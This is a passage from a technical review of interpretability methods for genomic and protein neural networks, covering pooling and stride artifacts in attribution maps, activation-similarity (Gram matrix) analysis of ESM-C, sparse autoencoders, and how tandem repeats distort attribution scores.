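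*Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) traced checkerboard patterns in computer-generated images to this kind of overlap, which is uneven whenever the stride does not divide the filter width. The image generators used deconvolution, in which each value of a small image contributes to a patch of a larger one. Calculating the gradient of a strided layer uses the same operation, so the checkerboard can appear in gradients too. In an image, the unevenness along the two axes multiplies, so an overlap ratio of 3 to 2 along each axis becomes 9 to 4. DNA has only one axis, so the effect should be milder than in images.

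The pattern can appear even when the stride divides the filter width. In an example from *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024), a 2 × 2 filter with stride 2 covers every pixel of a blank image exactly once. Three of its weights are 1 and the fourth is −1, so the gradient is 1 at three of every four pixels and −1 at the fourth. The extreme case is a filter of width 1 with stride 2, which two widely used image networks contain. Only a quarter of the pixels then receive any gradient, according to *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023). On DNA, half of the letters would receive a gradient.

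A real DNA filter has different weights for different letters, so the grid mixes with the sequence in any single map. Averaging over many sequences separates the two. Suppose letter $b$ has frequency $p_b$ at every position, the same gradient $g$ reaches every output, and the stride is $s$. Ignoring the ReLU, the average gradient-times-input score is

$$\bar G_i = g \sum_{j \,\equiv\, i \ (\mathrm{mod}\ s)} \; \sum_b p_b\, W_{b,j},$$

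which depends on $i$ only through its remainder after division by $s$. The average map therefore repeats every $s$ letters, unless the sums happen to be equal. Deeper layers add coarser grids, whose period in letters is the product of all the strides so far. Three layers of stride 2 give periods of 2, 4 and 8.

In this example the score is correct. The output of the 3-2-3-2 network does change more when an even position changes, so in silico mutagenesis would find the same alternation. Agreement between mutagenesis and gradients therefore does not rule out this artifact. Training can also build the pattern into the weights. *Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs* (2020) points out that the gradients that update the filters in such networks contain the same checkerboards, and concludes that these will affect the filters.

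### Max pooling

Max pooling is more common than strided filters in DNA models. It passes a gradient back only to the strongest response in each window, so whether a response gets any credit depends on which neighbours share its window. With non-overlapping windows of width $P$, the response's position modulo $P$ determines which neighbours those are.

Suppose a filter responds with strength 5 at one position and 4 at a position three letters later, and the max-pooling windows are 4 positions wide. The weaker response gets no gradient if both fall in the same window, but both get a gradient if a window boundary separates them. A boundary separates them in three of the four possible alignments, so moving the sequence by one letter can make a site disappear from the attribution map.

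Max pooling can give the attribution map of a tandem repeat a new period. Suppose that the CACACA filter scans a long CA repeat and a pool of width 5 follows. The filter matches fully at positions 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, so each pooling window contains two or three equal matches. If the software credits the first match in each window, the credited matches start at 0, 6, 10, 16, 20 and so on. Each passes its gradient to the six letters under the filter, so letters 0–5 get credit, then 6–11, 10–15, 16–21 and 20–25. Letters 10, 11, 20 and 21 get double credit. The DNA has a period of 2, but the map has a period of 10, which is close to one turn of the helix. In general, the new period is the least common multiple of the repeat length and the pool width.

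Ordinary DNA seldom produces exact ties, but a grid can still appear because neighbouring responses are usually related. A filter that has moved by one letter still covers almost the same letters, so the response of a filter that counts A's, for example, drifts up and down gradually. If it drifts like a random walk with steps of varying size, each end position of a width-4 window has the largest response with probability 5/16, and each middle position with probability 3/16. This leaves a four-letter grid in an average over many sequences, even random ones. If neighbouring responses were independent, every position would be equally likely to have the largest response, and the average would have no grid.

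Wide filters with stride 1, which are common in the first layer of DNA models, partly smooth out these grids. Odena and colleagues note that such layers remove patterns whose period divides the filter width and weaken others. If one position in every four gets the credit, a filter with 20 equal weights spreads it evenly, while one with 19 gives repeating scores of 5, 5, 5 and 4. A motif filter smooths less because it concentrates its weight on a few columns.

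### Evidence from images and sound

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, investigated where these patterns enter a trained image network. They computed the Fourier spectrum of the gradient at each layer of a ResNet50, a standard image classifier, and measured the share of power at high frequencies. This share jumped at each max-pooling step and stayed roughly stable between them. An untrained copy of the network followed nearly the same curve, so learning was not the cause. Replacing max pooling with average pooling reduced the effect markedly. The same comparisons gave similar results on another network, VGG16.

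This is good evidence that downsampling puts high frequencies into gradients, but high-frequency power does not imply a regular period. A gradient that jumps irregularly from pixel to pixel can have just as much. Odena and colleagues saw both kinds of pattern. They attributed the regular checkerboards to strides and believed that max pooling caused a less organised high-frequency pattern. Muzellec and colleagues also varied the stride of the max pools in VGG16. A stride of 1 reduced the high-frequency power, but a stride of 4 gave about as much as a stride of 2. The period of a true grid should have changed from 2 to 4 with the stride, but their summary was not designed to detect this.

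Sound is a closer analogue to DNA because it has a single axis. *Upsampling artifacts in neural audio synthesis* (2020) examined networks that generate audio through transposed convolution, also called deconvolution. Freshly initialised networks that received white noise produced tones at fixed frequencies. White noise has no period and the networks had no training, so the regularity came from the layers. The tones arose in the forward pass, but a strided DNA network also performs transposed convolution when it calculates gradients.

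### A periodic baseline in a DNA model

Rakowski, Monti and colleagues (2024) give the most direct report from genomics in *Metadata-guided Feature Disentanglement for Functional Genomics*. They trained a convolutional network on 1,152-letter windows of DNA to predict the results of 2,106 experiments on DNA accessibility and chromatin marks. Its design followed Basenji2, a larger model that shortens the sequence through repeated max pooling. They wanted to separate features that reflect biology from those that reflect laboratory technique, and they used integrated gradients to see which letters drove each feature.

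Rakowski and colleagues averaged the scores by position over three groups of sequences. The first was centred on protein footprints in heart tissue and the second on 4,457 CTCF motifs. The third consisted of negative sequences, which had fewer than two peaks across all the experiments. In all three groups the average scores had periodic peaks and were lopsided about the centre of the window. They suspected that the network's architecture caused this pattern, because it also appeared where there was almost no biological signal. They treated the pattern as a baseline and subtracted the average for 4,569 negative sequences before interpreting the other maps.

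Two features of the experiment support their suspicion, although they do not make these arguments. Negative sequences are real DNA with periods of their own, but these begin at different places in different windows, so they should largely cancel when averaged by position. A pattern that remains after averaging must be tied to the window. The pattern's lopsidedness also suggests that it does not come from the data, because training used each sequence and its reverse complement at random, so the data did not favor either side of the window. Training also shifted the sequences by up to 8 letters at random, which evidently did not prevent the pattern.

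Even so, the proposed cause remains a hypothesis. Rakowski and colleagues did not test other architectures, which they name as a direction for future work. They also did not shift the input to see whether the peaks moved, or compare the period with the widths of the pooling layers.

The pattern also remained visible after subtraction, especially in plots of absolute scores. This may be because, in the formula for $\bar G_i$, the grid multiplies the gradient $g$ from the rest of the network, so its ripples are larger where the gradient is larger. A fixed baseline from quiet sequences would then remove too little around a strong motif.

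An earlier model, described in *Sequential regulatory activity prediction across chromosomes with convolutional neural networks*, computes saliency maps only back to the layer after pooling, where each value summarises 128 letters. The gradient never passes back through the pooling layers, so they cannot add their pattern to the map. This choice was made to reduce computation. The resulting map is too coarse to resolve a 3-letter or 10-letter period of any origin.

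### Partial motifs and shifted copies

Architecture also affects what the filters learn. Peter Koo and Sean Eddy tested this in *Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs with convolutional neural networks*. They planted one to five binding motifs, drawn from a set of 12 proteins, in each of 25,000 random sequences of 200 letters, and trained small networks to identify which proteins' motifs were present. Each network had 30 first-layer filters of width 19 and 128 second-layer filters of width 5, with max pooling after each layer. They varied the width of the first pool and adjusted the second to keep the product of the two pool widths at 100. They repeated the experiment on real DNA from 12 protein-binding experiments. The table gives the share of first-layer filters that matched a relevant motif, and the accuracy as the area under the ROC curve (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect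 ranking).

| First pool width | Matches, planted motifs | Accuracy, planted motifs | Matches, real DNA | Accuracy, real DNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no pooling) | 0.7% | 0.972 | 2.0% | 0.918 |
| 2 | 0.7% | 0.966 | 10.7% | 0.911 |
| 4 | 12.7% | 0.955 | 50.7% | 0.907 |
| 10 | 97.3% | 0.964 | 75.3% | 0.903 |
| 25 | 98.0% | 0.973 | 74.7% | 0.903 |

The networks were almost equally accurate but had learned very different filters, because a network stops improving its filters once the loss is low. With little pooling, the second layer receives the positions of the first layer's responses, so it can assemble a motif from fragments. One filter may learn CAC and another GTG, and the second layer detects CACGTG when the two respond three letters apart. A wide pool discards the exact positions, so the network can reduce the loss only if each first-layer filter learns a whole motif.

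Further experiments support this explanation. In the network without pooling, 85% of the second-layer filters matched planted motifs, so the network did represent whole motifs, but in its second layer. When Koo and Eddy cut the second-layer filters to width 1, which prevents them from combining neighbouring positions, about three-quarters of the first-layer filters matched planted motifs despite a pool of width 2. With a pool of width 50 that moved only 2 letters at a time, the match rate was also 89%, so the width of the pool mattered more than the spacing of its grid. Filter width mattered less than pool width, since filters of width 9 still learned whole or nearly whole motifs behind a pool of width 25 and fragments behind a pool of width 4.

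Partial motifs can create the appearance of periodicity, though Koo and Eddy did not study periodicity itself. A single CACGTG site produces two responses three letters apart, one in each fragment filter. Copies of one motif in several filters have a similar effect. Koo and Eddy found that several filters often learned slightly different versions of the same motif, and that the number of such filters depended more on the random starting weights than on the motif's importance. An eight-letter motif can sit at 12 different offsets inside a filter of width 19, so copies in different filters need not line up. If three filters hold the motif at offsets 0, 4 and 8, one binding site produces three peaks, four letters apart, in the layer's total activation. Someone who looked only at that total might conclude that the DNA had three evenly spaced sites.

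Training a network with a strided layer can produce offset copies of the same filter. At stride 2, each filter lines up exactly only with sites at even positions or only with those at odd positions, so detecting a motif everywhere takes two copies offset by one letter. If one copy is weaker after training, the predicted effect of a site alternates between stronger and weaker as the site moves along the sequence one letter at a time.

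Fragments also make it easier to mistake a pattern created by the network for a biological one. Without pooling, 24% of the first-layer filters matched some motif in a standard database, but fewer than 1% matched a motif that was actually in the data. A database match can therefore link a repetitive fragment to a protein that has nothing to do with the prediction.

*Designing Interpretable Convolution-Based Hybrid Networks for Genomics* (Ghotra, Lee and colleagues, 2021) extended the work to networks that add attention or recurrent layers on top of the convolutions. Wide pooling again led the first layer to learn whole motifs, while networks with narrow pooling learned them only with exponential activations. On synthetic sequences, gradient-times-input maps identified the planted motifs more reliably when the first layer had learned whole motifs. Designers therefore face a trade-off, since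 removing the pools removes one source of grids but encourages fragments, while a wide pool encourages whole motifs but imposes a coarse grid.

### Tests that separate the two views

The simplest test is to shift the input by one letter, filling the gap at the end with the next letter from the genome, and compute the map again. A signal in the DNA moves with the sequence, while a grid stays where it was. Let $A(i,d)$ be the score of letter $i$ when the sequence has moved $d$ places, and suppose that it is the product of a part $u_i$ that belongs to the letter and a part $v$ that belongs to the grid, which has period $P$:

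$$A(i,d) = u_i \; v_{(i+d) \bmod P}.$$

Averaging over the shifts $d = 0, \dots, P-1$ gives $u_i$ times the average of $v$, which removes the grid and leaves the letter's own score, up to a constant factor. In the 3-2-3-2 example, a letter scores 3 at one shift and 2 at the next, so every letter averages 2.5. Averaging many unrelated sequences by position in the window gives the grid instead. With several pooling layers, $P$ is the product of their strides, and a shift of exactly $P$ letters should leave the map unchanged relative to the sequence, apart from effects at the ends.

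Image researchers have used versions of this test as a remedy. In DeepDream, which alters an image to strengthen a network's responses, Odena and colleagues got severe artifacts when they kept the network at a fixed position and weaker ones when they moved it at every step. Herdt and colleagues removed the checkerboard by averaging the gradient of each strided layer over shifts of zero and one pixel in each direction. They also averaged in the forward pass, so that the network itself no longer depended on the grid. This cut the accuracy of ResNet34, an image classifier, from 73% to 53%, though a deeper classifier lost only about 3 percentage points. ResNet34 had come to depend on the alignment of its grid, which is further reason not to regard the grid as a defect of the map alone.

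In some cases the pattern neither moves with the sequence nor stays in place, because it depends on both the sequence and the pooling windows. In the CA repeat with the pool of width 5, the double scores are at positions 10 and 11. Shifting the repeat by one letter changes the winners to 1, 5, 11 and 15 and moves the double scores to positions 5, 6, 15 and 16. Averaging over all five shifts still gives every letter the same score, 1.2, so it is better than relying on one shift. Networks that end in fully connected layers need more care, because those layers can weight each position differently, and a map may then change under a shift for reasons unrelated to pooling.

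Random sequences provide a second test. If the network has learned a periodic preference, as BPNet did for Nanog, a single random sequence may produce a periodic map, but the pattern starts at a different place in each sequence. Averaging the maps by position over thousands of random sequences therefore leaves only patterns tied to the window. Repeating this with an untrained copy of the network shows whether the architecture is enough to produce such a pattern. If the untrained copy has no pattern, the architecture may still be involved, because a grid depends on the weights and training could have enlarged it.

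The most informative test is to retrain the network with a different stride or pool width, because if the grid creates the periodicity, the period should change to match. Odena and colleagues saw strong period-2 artifacts in generated images when the first layer of the discriminator had stride 2, and only mild ones when it had stride 1. For a DNA model, one could train versions with pools of width 3, 4 and 5. A period created by the grid would change with the pool width, while codon periodicity would stay at 3 and the helical period near 10.5. A grid alone cannot have a period of 10.5, because strides and pools are whole numbers of letters, but a short track may not distinguish 10.5 from 10. The test is essential when the stride or pool width already matches a biological period, as with ContiTE's three-letter step.

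Retraining from new random seeds may not show whether a period comes from the DNA or from the grid. A period from the DNA should appear in every run, and so should a grid, because all the runs share one architecture. New seeds can reveal an accident of one training run, such as the particular offsets at which the copies of a motif ended up. If the spacing of the peaks changes from seed to seed while the pools stay the same, neither the DNA nor the grid explains it well.

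## What activation similarity shows about learned periodicity

A periodic attribution map does not show what the network has learned. The network may have a periodic representation, such as a direction along which its activations rise and fall once per turn of a helix. Or it may respond to each short stretch of letters separately, so its activations repeat only because the letters do. A sequence with a regular structure but no repeated letters distinguishes the two, because only a network with a periodic representation should still show the period there.

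One way to look for such representations is to compare the activations at different positions with each other. *Weird Features in Protein LLMs: The Gram Lens*, a post on the forum LessWrong by an independent researcher who works on AI for biology, proposes an image for this and names it the Gram lens. Let $h_i$ be the vector of a layer's activations at position $i$, and $\bar h$ the mean of these vectors over the sequence. The method subtracts the mean, scales each vector to length 1 and takes all pairwise products:

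$$v_i = \frac{h_i - \bar h}{\lVert h_i - \bar h \rVert}, \qquad G_{ij} = v_i \cdot v_j .$$

The table $G$, called the Gram matrix, has entries from −1 to 1. Its image has the sequence along both axes. The main diagonal is always 1 because each position matches itself. Subtracting the mean removes what all positions share, which would otherwise make every pair look alike. Scaling matters because a few positions often have very large activations. When the author omitted scaling for one protein, the images were far less informative.

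### Grids, checkerboards and stripes

A direction that is simply on or off produces a grid, because every position where it is on resembles every other such position. A wave looks different. Suppose that one direction $u$ carries a wave of period $T$, so that $h_i = \cos(\omega i)\,u$ with $\omega = 2\pi/T$. Before scaling, the similarity of positions $i$ and $j$ is

$$\cos(\omega i)\cos(\omega j) = \tfrac12\big[\cos(\omega(i-j)) + \cos(\omega(i+j))\big].$$

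The first term depends only on the distance between the positions and gives stripes parallel to the main diagonal. The second gives stripes that run the other way. Together they form a checkerboard. Positions one period apart can still have low similarity. With a period of 7, positions 0 and 7 are both at a crest and their product is 1, but positions 2 and 9 are both near zero and their product is 0.05. Scaling each activation to unit length would turn a pure wave into a pattern of only 1s and −1s, but in a real layer the other components of the activations keep the transitions gradual.

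Now let a second direction, at right angles to the first, carry the matching sine wave. The similarity becomes

$$\cos(\omega i)\cos(\omega j) + \sin(\omega i)\sin(\omega j) = \cos(\omega(i-j)),$$

which depends on distance alone. The image then has diagonal stripes and no checkerboard. For a period of 7, the similarity is 0.62 at offset 1, −0.90 at offset 3 and 1 at offset 7. This is a circular feature whose quantity is position in the sequence, with the same geometry that transformers trained on text appear to use for some numbers.

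A layer could also give each of the seven phases its own direction. With the mean subtracted, the similarity is then 1 at lags that are multiples of seven and −1/6 at all other lags, so the stripes are sharp. This representation takes six dimensions instead of two and is equivalent to three circles of equal size with periods of 7, 3.5 and 2.33.

Averaging the similarity along each diagonal cannot distinguish a checkerboard from stripes. At offset $k$, the average is $\tfrac12\cos(\omega k)$ for the single wave and $\cos(\omega k)$ for the circle, so the two curves differ only in height. The spread along the diagonal does distinguish them. At offset 7, the single wave gives values from 0.05 to 1, while the circle gives 1 everywhere.

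### Helices and barrels in ESM-C

The author applied the lens to ESM-C 300M, EvolutionaryScale's protein language model, which is a 30-layer transformer, unlike the small convolutional networks discussed so far. The first protein consists mostly of long alpha helices, coils in which the protein chain turns once every 3.6 amino acids. Its image has diagonal stripes seven amino acids apart. The author concludes that the model represents a helix by this repeating pattern and not by a single "helix" direction. They say they chose the protein and the layer partly because the image looked good, but they report the same stripes in many layers and in every protein with long helices that they examined.

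Why seven? Helices that wind around each other carry water-repelling amino acids in a repeating pattern of seven, so the period may already be in the protein's sequence, at least loosely. But a single helix also comes almost back to the same side after seven amino acids, since two turns take 7.2. A circle with the period of one turn would therefore produce a strong stripe at offset 7 as well. Three simple models give quite different similarities at shorter offsets:

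| Offset | Circle, period 7 | Seven separate directions | Circle, period 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| 2 | −0.22 | −0.17 | −0.94 |
| 3 | −0.90 | −0.17 | 0.50 |
| 4 | −0.90 | −0.17 | 0.77 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

All three models differ at offset 3. The post presents its results as images without similarity values, so it does not establish which model fits best. It describes the seven representations as far from orthogonal, which is some evidence against seven separate directions.

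The similarity also fades slowly along a helix, for which the author offers two explanations. The activations may be the sum of a pure helix pattern and a slowly changing signal of position, or the directions that hold the helix pattern may rotate gradually along the sequence. The contrast between stripes could distinguish these explanations, though the author did not test this. If the two parts add, the overall similarity falls with distance but the contrast stays the same, whereas rotation shrinks the contrast too. The test would need a very regular helix, because irregular ones would also blur distant stripes.

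The images for barrel-shaped proteins have patterns at two scales. Bacteriorhodopsin is a bundle of alpha helices that crosses a cell membrane. In one of the model's later layers, its image divides cleanly into helices and the loops between them, forming a coarse grid like one that a single slow wave would produce. The helices also contain a finer pattern of stripes and grids. Helices two apart are often more similar to each other than adjacent ones are, and they run through the membrane in the same direction. Outer membrane protein A, a bacterial barrel made of flat beta strands, gave a very similar coarse image. Its strands have a fine checkerboard pattern, which makes sense because their side chains point alternately into and out of the barrel.

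The author concedes that the coarse grid does not prove that the model has a long-period wave. The model could represent each helix and loop independently, in which case the regularity would come from the protein's repetitive structure. A single detector for "inside the membrane" would turn on and off at nearly regular intervals in bacteriorhodopsin, even though it has no period of its own.

To look at a less repetitive protein, the author asked a chatbot for an unremarkable one, and it chose the enzyme adenylate kinase. The later layers had short diagonal stripes that largely matched places where two parts of the chain run side by side in the same direction. Contacts between parts running in opposite directions left almost no trace. A diagonal stripe can therefore come from contact between two regions without any periodicity.

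These observations come from visual inspection of a handful of proteins in one model, ESM-C. They are reasonable evidence that its activations have a seven-residue pattern in long helices, but much weaker evidence about how the model represents that pattern.

### A network that has learned nothing

The post also describes a hypothetical model that has learned nothing about proteins and assigns a random vector of length 1 to every possible segment of six amino acids. In a space with many dimensions, random vectors are nearly at right angles to each other, so an ordinary protein gives an image with only the main diagonal. But if the protein contains two identical domains, each segment in the second copy gets the same vector as its match in the first, and a second diagonal appears at an offset equal to the distance between the copies. Such an image can therefore correctly show that a protein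 repeats without showing that the model has learned anything.

DNA makes this problem worse because it has fewer letters. There are 64 million possible segments of six amino acids, and if all were equally likely, a protein of 300 amino acids would have about a 1 in 1,500 chance of containing the same segment twice. DNA has only 4,096 possible six-letter segments, so a random 600-letter window contains about 43 pairs of identical ones. A tandem repeat of CA contains just two distinct segments, CACACA and ACACAC. After centring, the random model gives the repeat a similarity of 1 at even offsets and −1 at odd ones, which produces a perfect checkerboard of period 2 without any training.

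An untrained convolutional layer behaves much like this imaginary model. *On minimizers and convolutional filters* (2021) points out that a filter with random weights acts like a hash function, a rule that turns each short segment into an arbitrary number, as some fast methods for comparing genomes do. Random filters differ from random vectors in one important way, because they respond similarly to similar segments. With weights drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected product of one filter's responses to two segments $x$ and $x'$ of width $k$ is

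$$\mathbb{E}\big[(W\cdot x)(W\cdot x')\big] = \sum_{b,j} x_{b,j}\,x'_{b,j} = m,$$

where $m$ is the number of positions at which the two segments have the same letter. Over many filters, the similarity before centring therefore approaches $m/k$, the share of matching letters. A ReLU changes the values but leaves their order the same.

An untrained layer also shows imperfect repeats, but more faintly. One of the author's examples is the major facilitator superfamily, whose proteins carry molecules across membranes and consist of two similar halves. ESM-C's image has a clear stripe linking the halves. The author notes that an untrained model would show the stripe if the halves were identical. Because they are not, the author bets that ESM-C learned it. That is plausible, but to support the bet, the stripe needs to be stronger than the letter matches between the halves would produce. A transformer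 could also link the halves through in-context copying, since *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) found attention heads in protein language models that look up the aligned position in a repeated sequence.

The same reasoning gives a baseline for coding DNA. With the earlier made-up frequencies for G at the three codon positions (0.4, 0.2 and 0.3), two positions both hold G with probability 0.097 on average if their distance is a multiple of three, and 0.087 otherwise. The uneven frequencies therefore add only about 0.01 to an untrained layer's similarity for this letter. If a trained network had stripes of 0.3 or 0.5 at a period of three, the input alone probably could not explain them.

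The long-helix result holds up fairly well against this control. Helices have a regular shape but don't repeat the same six amino acids, so the random-vector model would give no stripes there. Looser patterns, such as water-repelling amino acids at every third or fourth position, could still produce faint stripes. The post does not show images from an untrained copy of ESM-C, which would be the obvious next step.

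### What sparse autoencoders can capture

In the post's main conclusion, the author doubts that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) reliably capture periodic structure in biological models. An SAE rewrites the activations at each position as a sum of a few directions, called latents, from a large learned set. The doubt follows from the signatures above. A latent with activation $z_i$ at position $i$ contributes $z_i z_j$ to the similarity of positions $i$ and $j$. This gives a grid or checkerboard whatever the values of $z_i$, so no single latent can produce a diagonal stripe.

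Several SAE latents together can represent a circular feature. Three directions 120 degrees apart are enough, since any point on the circle can be rebuilt by mixing the nearest two. For a period of seven amino acids, an SAE could also use seven latents, each active at every seventh position. The author writes that diagonals are incompatible with features that an SAE could resolve independently, but for a circle this is true only in that the SAE splits one feature into several. Someone who looked at those latents one at a time would see three or seven periodic features without learning that they form a circle.

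Diagonal stripes that do not repeat are harder to explain. If every position has its own representation, a protein of 300 amino acids needs about 300 directions, which a small set of latents cannot cover. The author finds layers dominated by diagonals from the first layer of ESM-C onwards, and reports them in the early layers of other biological models. They suggest these might be waves that are active only in parts of the sequence, but say they do not know.

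*Priors in Time* (2025) argues that SAEs have a related weakness on text models, because their usual objective treats successive positions as independent while language model activations depend strongly on context. An SAE can miss structure that unfolds along the sequence when more concepts are active than its sparsity budget allows. The paper's alternative predicts each activation from the preceding ones, then looks for sparse features in what remains. This seems well suited to periodic features, which are predictable by definition, though the paper's results are for ordinary text.

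SAEs do find periodic latents in proteins. For *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on ESM-2 650M, an older transformer than ESM-C. They found several kinds of helix latent, including one for the start of a helix and one for buried helices. The Gram lens post points to helix latents from this work whose activations clearly correspond to the stripes. The post also gives the best answer to the doubts about SAEs, which is that the two methods are complementary. The Gram matrix shows the whole pattern but cannot identify the directions behind it, because rotating all the activations together leaves every similarity unchanged. SAE latents identify directions, but a researcher would have to find every relevant latent to see the whole pattern.

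Changing an SAE's training objective can help or hurt its ability to learn periodic features. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* describes an SAE for ESM-2 with an added penalty that favours similar latent activations between each position and at least one neighbour within a window of three amino acids. Helices and strands partly motivated this design, and because the neighbour need not be adjacent, the penalty tolerates the alternating pattern of a strand. But a latent that fired only at every seventh amino acid would have no similar neighbour within the window, so the penalty would discourage the kind of latent needed to represent a seven-residue circle.

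### Evidence from DNA models

The Gram lens post's author also built a small convolutional language model for bacterial DNA. According to an informal comment, its images for a given protein visibly resembled those from a much more heavily trained protein transformer, including patterns in which similarity depended mainly on the distance between positions. If this holds up, it would be the most direct sign that a small convolutional network learns such representations. But the comment included no images or measurements, and nobody appears to have repeated the comparison.

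The author makes a second, even weaker claim that the barrel pattern, a fine wave on the crests of a slow one, is apparently universal across biological sequence models, including those trained on raw DNA. They say they strongly recall seeing it in their own DNA model but did not have the data at hand, so they kept the claim in a footnote.

Even with the data, a stripe at offset 10 or 11 inside a gene would be difficult to interpret in a DNA model, because it could reflect the shape of the protein or the shape of the DNA. One turn of an alpha helix takes 3.6 amino acids, which is 10.8 letters of DNA, and one turn of the DNA itself takes about 10.5. In a 600-letter gene, these periods are less than two frequency bins apart.

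The same comment describes how the small model represented the binding motifs of two bacterial proteins, CRP and FNR. Both motifs are 22 letters long and palindromic, meaning they read the same on both DNA strands. The author had hoped for one unit per motif but instead found a group of units, each active at one position in the motif. Such units would produce a short diagonal stripe wherever the image compares one CRP site with another. A row of evenly spaced sites would therefore produce regularly spaced stripes, even though no unit in the model has learned a period.

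Guan, He and Zhang (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models*, provide firmer data on what a small DNA model contains. They trained an SAE with 8,192 latents on the third layer of HyenaDNA-small, a human DNA language model that uses long convolutions instead of attention. Some latents matched single letters, including one whose peaks consistently lined up with the letter C across a 500-letter stretch of chromosome 14. Others matched known binding sites with fairly high precision, though they often missed sites. Guan and colleagues compared latents only with letters and a database of binding motifs, so they would not have recognised a latent for codon position or for a turn of the helix, and their study is not evidence that such latents are absent.

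A periodic output doesn't require a periodic representation, as the earlier Fourier analysis of networks that predict a letter from its surroundings shows. After pooling neighbouring frequencies, *Context dependent prediction in DNA sequence using neural networks* found peaks in the human genome at periods of very roughly 222, 125, 87 and 54 letters. The same analysis gave nearly the same peaks for two models that contain no network and only count how often each letter follows or sits between given strings. The larger of these models uses at most 14 letters on either side, so it can't represent a period of 222 letters. The period must come from slow changes in the DNA along the chromosome that make some stretches easier to predict than others. Similar peaks in the share of G and C letters support this reading. The researchers judged the peaks by eye, without a significance test.

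### Counting periodic features

How common are periodic features in small convolutional networks? No controlled count seems to exist. The nearest thing is the classification by Adams and colleagues, who sorted the latents of their protein SAEs by activation pattern. They called a latent periodic if it met three conditions on the sequences that activated it most strongly:

- More than half of the distances between its activations take one of the same two values.
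- It has more than ten separate active regions per sequence.
- Its strongest active region has a median length of less than ten amino acids.

Allowing two distances suits a helix, which turns once every 3.6 amino acids and so produces gaps of 3 and 4. Adams and colleagues applied the rule to several layers and found that the mix of activation patterns stayed largely the same when they gave the SAE more latents.

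Even so, this count of latents in a transformer can't separate learned periods from periods in the input. A latent for a single amino acid passes the test if its strongest sequences are tandem repeats, and they may well be. A circle that the SAE splits into seven latents counts seven times. A helix latent that is active in only one or two short helices per protein fails the second condition.

The rule would apply to convolutional filters with little change, but the count would need to be compared with counts from an untrained copy of the network and from sequences with the repeats removed. BPNet predicts stronger Nanog binding when sites placed in random DNA are whole helical turns apart, which remains the best-controlled evidence that a convolutional network has learned a period. But that experiment measured the model's predictions, and nobody seems to have checked whether its hidden layers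 represent the period as a wave, a circle or a set of separate spacing detectors.

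## How repeats distort attribution scores and motif discovery

A repeat in the input can distort an attribution map even if the network has no periodic representation. A single filter that matches CACACA is enough, because copies of CACACA overlap within a longer repeat and each attribution method divides the credit among them differently. These distortions follow from the definitions of the methods, so a network small enough to check by hand can show them. On trained networks, researchers have measured how much attribution methods disagree and how many spurious motifs result, but no published experiment seems to isolate the effect of tandem repeats.

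### One filter and a CA repeat

Suppose a filter six letters wide adds 1 for each letter that matches CACACA, with a bias of −4 and a ReLU. A full match gives 6 − 4 = 2, and four or fewer matching letters give 0. The DNA on either side contains only G and T, which match nothing in the filter, and the network outputs the sum of the filter's responses at all positions (sum pooling).

A single copy of CACACA gives an output of 2. The 12-letter tract (CA)₆, or CACACACACACA, has four full matches, starting at letters 1, 3, 5 and 7, so it gives an output of 8, which is four times as large even though the tract is only twice as long.

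Under gradient times input, a letter's score is the number of active windows that contain it. Letter 1 is in one such window and letter 5 is in three, so the tract's scores are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1. Letters in the middle of the tract therefore look three times as important as the same letters in a lone copy, which each score 1, although the filter responds equally to every match.

Integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline gives a third of these values. On the path from zero to the real input, the ReLU's input at a full match is 6α − 4. This is positive only when α is above 2/3, so the gradient is 1 for the last third of the path and 0 earlier. The tract's scores then add up to 8, as completeness requires. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives the same scores, because the ReLU's output rises by 2 when its input rises by 6.

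In silico mutagenesis gives a score profile with the same shape as gradient times input. Changing a middle letter in a repeat breaks three matches, reducing each from 2 to 1, which lowers the total score by 3. The same change in a single copy lowers it by 1.

With global max pooling instead of the sum, the model keeps only the strongest response in the whole sequence, so the lone copy and the tract both give 2. Changing any one letter of the tract does not lower the output, because letters 1–6 and 7–12 are separate copies and at least one always stays intact.

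| | Lone copy, sum | Tract, sum | Lone copy, global max | Tract, global max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 2 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient times input, middle letter | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 or 0, depending on which copy gets the credit |
| Integrated gradients, middle letter | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 or 0, likewise |
| Cost of changing a middle letter | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

So a repeat can look either three times as important as a single site or completely unimportant, even with the same DNA and the same filter. The inflation grows with the filter's width because, inside a long tract with a repeating unit of $p$ letters, a matching filter of width $w$ has about $w/p$ active windows over every letter. That number is 3 for the CACACA filter and would be 19 for a filter of Basset's width that matches a run of A's.

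A score of 3 correctly describes the network, and it may also describe the biology, since a protein's affinity for a stretch of DNA depends on a sum over all the places it can bind. But the taller letters don't indicate a stronger motif, because the filter matches each copy in the repeat exactly as well as it matches a lone copy. The zeros under max pooling are also correct for single-letter changes, none of which affects the output. Changing letters 6 and 7 together breaks all four matches and lowers the output to 1, but standard mutagenesis doesn't test pairs.

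Many networks use max pools of intermediate width, which can enlarge a repeat's effect on the output while hiding the repeat from single-substitution scores. Suppose a pool of width 40 follows the filter and the network adds up the pooled values. A 200-letter CA tract that fills five pools gives an output of 10, five times that of a lone copy. No single substitution lowers this output, because every pool still contains other intact copies. If ties go to the first match, gradient times input shows one block per pool. These five blocks, 40 letters apart, look like evenly spaced binding sites.

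Methods that look for sufficient evidence handle redundancy better. One such method, sufficient input subsets, is included in *seqgra* (Krismer, Hammelman and Gifford, 2022), a software package for testing networks on simulated DNA. It searches for sets of letters that keep the prediction above a threshold when all other letters are masked. In the max-pooled example, any intact copy of CACACA would qualify at a threshold of 1.5. The result is yes or no for each letter, so it does not show how much the other copies contribute.

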